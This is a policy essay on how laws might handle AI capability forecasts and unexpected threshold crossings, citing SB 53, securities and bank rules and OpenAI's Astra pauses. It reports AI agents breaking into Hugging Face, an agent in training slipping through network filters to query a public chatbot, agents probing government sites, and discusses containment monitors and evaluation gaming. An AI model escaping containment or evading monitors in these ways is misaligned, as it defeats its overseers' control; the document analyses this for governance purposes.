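California's SB 53 already punishes some false statements about AI risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), frontier developers may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a good-faith statement that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

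The exception applies only if the developer's statement is both honest and reasonable. A developer might sincerely believe a forecast from three badly tuned proxy runs, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable because the developer took too little care.

SB 53's ban on false statements is not well suited to capability forecasts. The law doesn't require developers to make any. If a developer volunteers a 95% bound and the model exceeds it, the statement wasn't necessarily false, because a 95% bound allows for some failures. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a statement about a planned model isn't covered. The ban also doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable when it was made.

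The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, the price of about ten hours on the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. Only large developers have to pay it, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If a false forecast saves $100 million, and the state has a one-in-four chance of proving it was false, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to remove the gain. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 shows that amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million, which would also have been far too low to remove that gain.

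Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the first public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with High cyber capability, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The company had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

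The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. If a case reached court, OpenAI could argue that its reading was reasonable even if wrong, so ambiguous wording gives a company some protection under SB 53. No one can hold a developer to a forecast unless it names the test, the score and the conditions.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, using the state's older unfair competition and nuisance laws. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that state senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, while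 ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the company responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The allegations are unproven. Even if the state wins, the case would set a limited precedent for forecasts, because it concerns safeguards that OpenAI said it already had. A court can check such a statement against the facts at the time, but a forecast can turn out wrong without having been misleading.

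### Forecasts in securities law

American securities law treats forecasts as a special kind of statement. Companies regularly predict their sales and profits, and shareholders may sue when the predictions fail. Pillsbury's *When is a cautionary statement not meaningful* explains that Congress passed a law in 1995 to reduce frivolous suits of this kind. The law included a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions.

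Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ. If the warnings are inadequate, the company is still protected unless the investor proves that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing it was false or misleading. Either protection is enough, so some courts treat the speaker's knowledge as irrelevant when the warnings are adequate, which means a company could escape liability for a forecast it did not believe.

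The safe harbour applies only to private suits, so it doesn't stop the government from bringing its own case. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists exclusions that include initial public offerings, takeover bids made to shareholders, and financial statements that follow standard accounting rules. An AI company's forecasts in the prospectus for its initial public offering would therefore not be protected.

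An AI law should copy only part of this. It should copy the use of specific warnings, because "this forecast assumes no more than 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning" gives a regulator something to check during the run, while "actual results may differ" does not. It should not copy the rule, noted in a summary by PolicyRisk, that companies have no duty to update their forward-looking statements. A developer often learns during training that its forecast was too low, and that is when a correction does most good. The victims of a stolen model also never agreed to rely on anyone's forecast, unlike investors, who choose to buy shares and can spread their money across many companies.

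### A penalty that makes honesty the best policy

Courts and regulators can rarely prove what a forecaster believed. A scoring rule avoids the need to prove it, by making an honest estimate the cheapest one to file. Let q be an upper bound that should hold 95% of the time, and y the score the finished model gets. The penalty is

0.95 × (y − q) if y is above q, and

0.05 × (q − y) otherwise.

Suppose a developer files a bound of 60. If the model scores 70, the developer has underestimated by 10 points and the penalty is 9.5. If the model scores 50, the developer has overestimated by 10 points and the penalty is 0.5.

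To see why honesty minimises the expected penalty, imagine that the developer raises its bound slightly. Let P be the chance that the model will score above the bound. For each point the bound goes up, the penalty falls by 0.95 if the model does score above it, and rises by 0.05 if it doesn't. The expected change per point is

0.05 × (1 − P) − 0.95 × P = 0.05 − P.

While P is above 5%, this is negative, so raising the bound saves the developer money. Once P is below 5%, raising it further costs money. The expected penalty is lowest when P is exactly 5%, which is the definition of an honest 95% bound. For the developer that expects a score of 50, give or take 12:

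| Filed bound | Chance that the model exceeds it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 4.79 |
| 60 | 20% | 1.86 |
| 70 | 5% | 1.24 |
| 80 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.04% | 2.00 |

The rule discourages forecasts that are too high as well as too low, which a fine for every miss would not do. But the expected penalty changes little near its minimum. Filing 60 instead of 70 adds only 0.62 points. If filing just under 60 lets the developer skip a $100 million upgrade, each point has to cost more than about $160 million to make an honest forecast the less expensive choice. Even an honest developer should then expect to pay about $200 million per model, because forecasting is difficult.

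A regulator could refund most of these penalties by paying each developer the average penalty of its competitors. The refund wouldn't depend on the developer's own forecast, so the developer would have the same incentive to forecast honestly. A better solution is to reduce the temptation to forecast low. If the law sets a fixed date for slow and expensive security work, a developer can't avoid that work with a low forecast, and the scoring rule only has to keep forecasts honest for cheaper duties.

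### How bank regulators test forecasts

Banks can have a similar incentive. A bank may use its own risk model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses, so it gains if the model makes the risk look small. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard for bank supervisors, addresses this by comparing the model's estimates with later results.

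Every day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions, meaning days with a larger loss. The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
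| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 | More capital for each further exception |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Automatic increase, and possibly a ban on using the model |

In simplified terms, if the model estimates a bank's risk at $100 million, the bank must hold $150 million after four exceptions, $170 million after five and $200 million after ten. Individual trading desks face a similar test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions at this level must use the regulator's standard formula instead of the bank's model.

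The extra capital corrects the estimate more than it punishes the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days, not 99%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that, if trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 increases the requirement by 13%, which roughly makes up the difference.

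An AI regulator could widen a developer's intervals in the same way. Suppose a developer's 95% bounds have been failing 10% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the regulator would need to multiply the gap between the central estimate and the bound by about 1.28 to correct this. A bound 20 points above the central estimate would move to nearly 26 points above it, and the next model might then fall under duties that would not have applied under the developer's original forecast. This would give the developer a reason to forecast well, even without the threat of a large fine.

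Two details of the bank rules would also suit AI. If a bank can't calculate its result or its risk estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank doesn't benefit from losing the data. Banks must also calculate what their result would have been if they had left the previous day's positions unchanged, which separates errors in the risk model from the effects of later trades. Similarly, an AI developer could test its finished model twice, once with the tools and number of attempts it assumed in its forecast, and once with the best elicitation available. The first score would test the forecast, and the second would determine what protection the model needs.

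### Too few models to judge by

Even 250 results aren't enough to tell reliably whether a bank's model is accurate. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days. The Basel Committee found no cut-off that kept both kinds of error low, so it created the amber zone, in which supervisors can ask for more information before acting.

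An AI developer might train two models a year at the largest scale. Over three years it would make six forecasts, each of which should hold 90% of the time. If the developer is well calibrated, meaning that its 90% forecasts really do hold 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chances are:

- no misses: 0.9⁶ = 53.1%
- exactly one miss: 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 35.4%
- two or more misses: 100% − 53.1% − 35.4% ≈ 11.4%

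A regulator that punished developers for two misses in six forecasts would therefore punish about one good forecaster in nine. An overconfident developer, whose "90%" forecasts hold only 70% of the time, would have a 42% chance of missing no more than once and escaping punishment. If the regulator waited for three misses, it would punish only 1.6% of good forecasters, but 74% of the overconfident ones would escape. By the time it had even six results, the developer might be using different training methods, and the early forecasts would no longer be relevant.

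Developers can provide more data by forecasting each model's results on several tests, or the score of each checkpoint. The errors in these forecasts are not independent, though. An unexpectedly good training method could push a model above its forecast bound on every test, and the regulator would have learned about only one surprise. Combining results from several companies would help show whether the industry's forecasts are too narrow, but not which company is at fault.

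The size of a miss is often more informative than the number of misses. If a developer forecasts 50 with a standard deviation of 12 and the model scores 86, the developer's stated uncertainty implies that a score that high should occur about once in 740 models. One miss that large is good evidence that the forecasting method was wrong, whereas a one-point miss is hardly evidence at all.

Weak evidence can still justify a mild response. In an older text, the Basel Committee describes its system as a balance between the limits of comparing forecasts with outcomes and the need for incentives. For AI, two small forecasting errors might justify requiring a wider forecast interval and asking about the developer's method, while a serious penalty should require evidence of dishonesty or carelessness as well as a poor record.

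### Weak tests and early stopping

All these comparisons assume that someone measures the finished model fairly, and usually the developer does the measuring. Suppose it files a forecast that the model will score at most 59, and the true score is 66. If weak elicitation lowers the measured score by 10 points, the developer reports 56 and the forecast looks correct. The developer could also benefit because the low score could exempt the model from later safeguards.

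A developer can also stop training early. If a checkpoint scores 58, the developer could end the run, report that the model stayed below the bound, and continue from the same checkpoint a month later under a new name. A less capable model is usually less dangerous, so the law only needs to prevent developers from stopping early to avoid having a forecast compared with the result. The original forecast could apply to any model trained further from that checkpoint until the developer files a new one. Developers should also report the last score of every run they abandon, and a missing score should count as a miss, as it does for banks.

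Sealed forecasts prevent developers from changing their predictions afterwards. Before training, the developer gives the regulator a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even one digit would produce a different code, so when the developer reveals the forecast after testing, the regulator can confirm that it is the original. The regulator should accept only one sealed forecast per run, because otherwise a developer could file ten and reveal whichever looked best.

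The developer would have to give the regulator the upper bound of its forecast openly, because a forecast can't trigger duties if nobody can read it. It could seal only the commercial details behind the bound, such as its data recipe. The developer should keep the bound from the people who test the model, so that they don't know which score would embarrass the company.

A regulator also needs records that it can check years later, including the proxy runs, internal estimates, test logs and tested checkpoints. With a saved checkpoint, testers can repeat a suspicious evaluation using better elicitation. SB 53 requires much less. A developer that redacts a document it must publish under the law has to keep the full version for five years. According to LegiPlex, SB 1047 would also have given the Attorney General access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Keeping old checkpoints gives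 thieves more to steal, so developers should store them offline.

Such records can be hard to obtain later. In California's lawsuit, the state Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A duty to preserve named records and hand them over on request would reduce disputes about what a developer must produce.

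Outside auditors can test the model and compare the filed forecast with the developer's internal ones. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. An early draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly, and the final law dropped them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government the power to verify their claims, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to find fault, so the regulator should assign auditors or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

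Employees may know about a dishonest forecast before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover outside specialists who help test a model.

### Whether liability makes forecasts worse

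Liability could make forecasts vague or discourage developers from making them. A company that fears a lawsuit over a numerical forecast might replace it with "some improvement in biology is possible". Its lawyers might also tell researchers not to write down their doubts, which would leave the company less prepared for a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer can reduce its legal risk by saying as little as the law allows.

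Commenters on the LessWrong forum debated this problem under the post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One pointed out that companies already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another that such reasons can always get stronger. The best reply to the objection, also made there, is that a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm if the law also requires companies to give enough detail.

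The law could require developers to file capability forecasts on a standard form that includes the test, the elicitation method, the upper bound and the probability that the bound will hold. A developer that left any of these blank, or filed nothing, would have to apply the same safeguards as if it had forecast that the model would cross the threshold. Vagueness would then bring heavier duties. The form could also include the range of estimates among the company's own forecasters. If filings routinely showed disagreement, one pessimistic email would be weaker evidence that the company lied, and researchers would have less reason to keep quiet.

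A safe harbour could remove most of the remaining fear. If a developer used a reasonable method, reported what its staff believed and corrected the forecast on time, it would owe no fine or damages if the forecast proved wrong, though the regulator could still widen its next interval. The protection should cover only the forecast. If poor security let someone steal the model, people harmed as a result should still be able to sue over the security.

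## What must happen when a model crosses a threshold unexpectedly

A developer that made an honest mistake in its forecast may owe no fine, but it still has a model that is more dangerous than its safeguards were designed to handle. The developer's options depend mainly on who already has access to the model.

### The steps still available

| Step | During training | In internal deployment | Released through a service | Weights public |
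|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The training run | Also staff use | Also customers' use | Only work on the next version |
| Secure | Checkpoints and cluster | Also company systems the model can reach | Same as internal deployment | Too late for this model |
| Restrict | To a few testers | To a few staff and tasks | To vetted customers, with stricter filters | Only on the developer's own service |
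| Notify | Regulator | Regulator and staff | Also customers and likely victims | Everyone at risk |
| Retest | Yes, in containment | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so can anyone else |
| Withdraw | Nothing to withdraw | From staff | From customers | From download sites, but copies remain |
| Delete | Works if nobody has stolen a copy | Same | Same | The developer's own copies only |

During training, the developer can pause the run without losing much work, because it can resume from the last checkpoint. It also has to move its checkpoints to more secure storage, since a pause doesn't prevent theft. Retesting requires running the model, so the pause needs an exception for tests in strong containment. Deleting the checkpoints removes the risk of theft but destroys the evidence needed to check whether the model crossed the threshold. Keeping one encrypted copy offline is usually a better compromise.

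A model that crosses a threshold during internal deployment may already have changed company systems. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company can quickly cut off staff access to the model, but it must also cancel the model's passwords and access keys and check any code it wrote.

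If customers use the model through the developer's service, the developer can tighten its filters or switch off access within hours. It can also search its records for people who have misused the new ability. It can't take back answers that customers have saved, including any working attack code, or stop a competitor from training another model on those answers. Suddenly switching off access also hurts customers who depend on the model, some of whom may be using it to defend their systems.

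Once the weights are public, the most useful step is to warn potential targets of attacks and help them prepare. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can use its own copy to find software flaws and report them to the software's maintainers. Because so little else works after publication, the developer should do its most thorough testing beforehand. It should also leave a safety margin, since future post-training methods could push the model over a threshold a year later.

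### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a well-documented example of a developer discovering before release that its model had crossed a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

The first pause came after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its training systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds did not require this pause, because it followed a containment failure, not a finding about what a model could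 do.

On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the decision to the previous night, while the August 18 post dates it to August 7. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

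OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. The framework lists the required safeguards for the High level but left those for Critical to be written later. OpenAI therefore had to decide what the Critical standard required when it already had a model that might need those safeguards.

OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The company could argue that this was enough, because the framework requires a total halt only until OpenAI has specified a standard. By August 18, OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements and started to put them in place. But outsiders can't tell from the August posts whether the standard was complete on August 7, and so whether the framework required a total halt that day.

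OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which powerful models used tools. From August 7, it monitored every use of Astra with tools. The framework required adequate safeguards during development, but OpenAI itself chose this monitoring and the rule, described earlier, that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

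The largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was also on hold, was meant for future versions of Astra, so the halt rule arguably covered it. OpenAI restarted it on August 28. Four days later, the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree. Under it, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

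The confirmation took time because the first results were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. While working on it, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Using them outside a laboratory would have been an attack, which is a good reason to apply precautions at the first suspicion rather than after confirmation.

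A second pause began on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the run did not stop for two and a half hours. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, the 30-minute rule should have stopped the run much sooner.

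OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider decision to September 25, so the full pause may have lasted for about six of the eleven days before October 1.

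OpenAI paused because an assumption behind its safety case had turned out to be false, which is a clearer trigger than a disputed test score. No capability threshold required this pause either. The pause also covered evaluations, which relied on the containment that had failed, so testers had to wait for the repair.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made some of these emergency measures standing rules. The company now trains its leading models without an internet connection and holds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. OpenAI also investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm.

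### Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

That explains how the ability arose, but not whether anyone had forecast it. A company can foresee an ability it isn't aiming for, and the general trend was publicly known. OpenAI had been planning since December 2025 as though each new model might reach its High level for cybersecurity. But a company needs something to compare its forecast with, and Anthropic's policy at the time had a formal threshold for biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. Anthropic could handle the model carefully, but it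 had no written rule for when to act.

Anthropic gave access to the preview only to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It later released models in pairs, with the more heavily safeguarded Fable for the public and the less restricted Mythos for a smaller group.

OpenAI borrowed part of this approach for Astra, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Restricting customer access makes sense for an ability that helps defenders as well as attackers, but it doesn't prevent theft or accidents inside the company. The model probably crossed the threshold during training, so those risks would have begun before any customer could use it.

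### Whether the developer has to report it

A crossing that has harmed nobody is generally not a reportable incident under the laws now in force.

A high score on a hacking test, like Astra's in August, is not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone gets unauthorised access to the weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

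Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The state might still learn of a crossing from the summary of internal risks that large developers send every three months. If a company sent one on August 1 and discovered a crossing on August 7, the next summary would be due almost three months later.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which could make a promise to halt legally binding. But OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The Preparedness Framework also covers situations where OpenAI says its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". If California had accused OpenAI of breaking the halt rule in August, the company could have replied that the rule was not part of its legal framework. The state might then have had to argue that OpenAI had misled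 the public about how it manages risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, doesn't close the gap. It uses much the same definition of an incident and gives developers 72 hours to report one.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and also covers serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights. These provisions therefore wouldn't require a company to report discovering that its model was dangerous, although they would require it to report the model's theft.

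Two other European rules come closer to covering an unexpected crossing. A company that has signed the Code must update its report on a released model if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. An unexpected crossing after release would often qualify, but a crossing during training would not, because the company usually hasn't filed the report yet. The Act's two-week notice requirement may apply if a model below the compute threshold turns out to match the most advanced models. A model already above that threshold would not need a new notice just because it had learned to make biological weapons.

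The FRONTIER Act would go a little further. According to a summary of the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill's definition of an incident includes theft of weights and loss of control, but not crossing a threshold. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including risk from internal use. That could cover a crossing if the developer accepted that the crossing created such a risk. A clearer rule would name the test result that starts the deadline and apply as soon as the developer can't rule out a crossing.

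### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

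A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

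The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Either side could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary protects companies from arbitrary orders, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. If the test results are unclear, as Astra's were in August, the Secretary could have trouble showing that a catastrophe is impending. A developer could also admit that its model had crossed a threshold and argue that its safeguards made the risk remote.

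The bill's outside assessors who examine the largest developers would have access to unredacted records and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller company might have no such assessor, in which case the government would depend on what the company chose to report.

Emergency orders suit problems that a developer can solve in weeks. If a model needed the 18-month security upgrade described earlier, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order and six final orders. Five of the final orders would be renewals, and each would need a fresh finding. An order to stop using a model also doesn't protect its weights, though the Secretary could make better security a condition for lifting the order.

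Violations could cost $10 million a day, about four times the daily price of the 50,000 chips in the earlier examples, and wilful ones would be crimes. These penalties are enough to make most companies comply. It is less certain that a Secretary would issue the order. In September, on the weekend after OpenAI announced its second pause, Condon reported President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could do so if the Secretary did not act.

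### An immediate halt or a grace period

A law could require a developer to stop as soon as it discovers that its model has crossed a threshold, or give it time to put safeguards in place first. An early version of SB 1047 gave developers up to 30 days after training to report an honest error, but excused the error only if they also stopped operating the model until it met the bill's requirements.

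A halt is expensive mainly because chips sit idle and the developer loses time. At the price assumed earlier, 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day, so a two-week halt would cost about $34 million if the developer could not use them for anything else. A delayed release could cost much more. For comparison, experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computation just to investigate the July break-in.

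Whether a halt is worth its cost depends on the risk that remains after cheaper precautions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of running a model carries a 0.05% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a day, so halting is worth the $2.4 million it costs. If moving the run into an isolated environment removes 90% of the risk, the expected damage falls to $500,000 a day, and the developer can reasonably continue. This is the best argument for what OpenAI did with Astra in August, when it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. But somebody has to check that the isolation removes 90% of the risk, and the September incident showed that a developer can be wrong about this.

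A grace period is risky because the model may keep improving while the developer prepares. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a model gained 24 points with a 7% increase in total compute, an amount a large developer could use within days. Any grace period should therefore cover the paperwork and building work, but not further training of the model that crossed the threshold.

Strict halts also give developers a reason not to test their models. If a test has a 20% chance of revealing that a model has crossed a threshold, and a crossing triggers a halt that costs $34 million, running the test costs the developer an expected $6.8 million on top of the test's price. A developer that skips the test avoids that expense and can later say it didn't know about the crossing.

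The law can reverse this by treating a skipped test as a crossing. Skipping the test then costs $34 million for certain, and running it is much cheaper. The developer could still test badly on purpose, so the regulator should be able to send in its own testers. The law could also reward early reports by letting a developer that reports a suspicion continue isolated work while it investigates, and making one that hides it stop everything.

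A halt that binds only one company puts it behind its competitors, which makes voluntary promises to stop hard to keep. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal to require all developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure. Perplexity is calculated directly from the loss, the quantity developers can forecast best, so they would have good warning of these thresholds. But it indicates specific dangers less directly than a test of hacking or biology does, and OpenAI has not proposed an exact level.

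The law could set a different deadline for each step:

| Step | Time allowed after the developer can't rule out a crossing |
|---|---|
| Stop the model using tools outside strong containment | Minutes |
| Reduce access to the weights to the few people who need it | One day |
| Notify the regulator | Three days |
| Retest with outside testers | A few weeks, with no training that could make the model more capable |
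| Install slow security measures | As long as needed, with no training beyond the level the site can protect |

A developer whose model is already on sale could restrict the dangerous ability at once and give customers a few weeks to move their other work elsewhere, unless the restriction proved easy to get around.

The developer and the regulator also need to know when a halt can end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a long search for a framework that states what must be true before work resumes. The search turned up no numbers, only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", with RAND's levels for weight security as the one real exception. The post also describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a higher standard for resuming work than for stopping it, so that a developer doesn't restart with barely adequate safeguards and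 have to stop again after the next test.

OpenAI's two pauses show how much the wording matters. In August, the company wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, and only the company could judge when it had enough. In September, it promised to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network and to test the system against further attacks, both of which an outside inspector could have checked.
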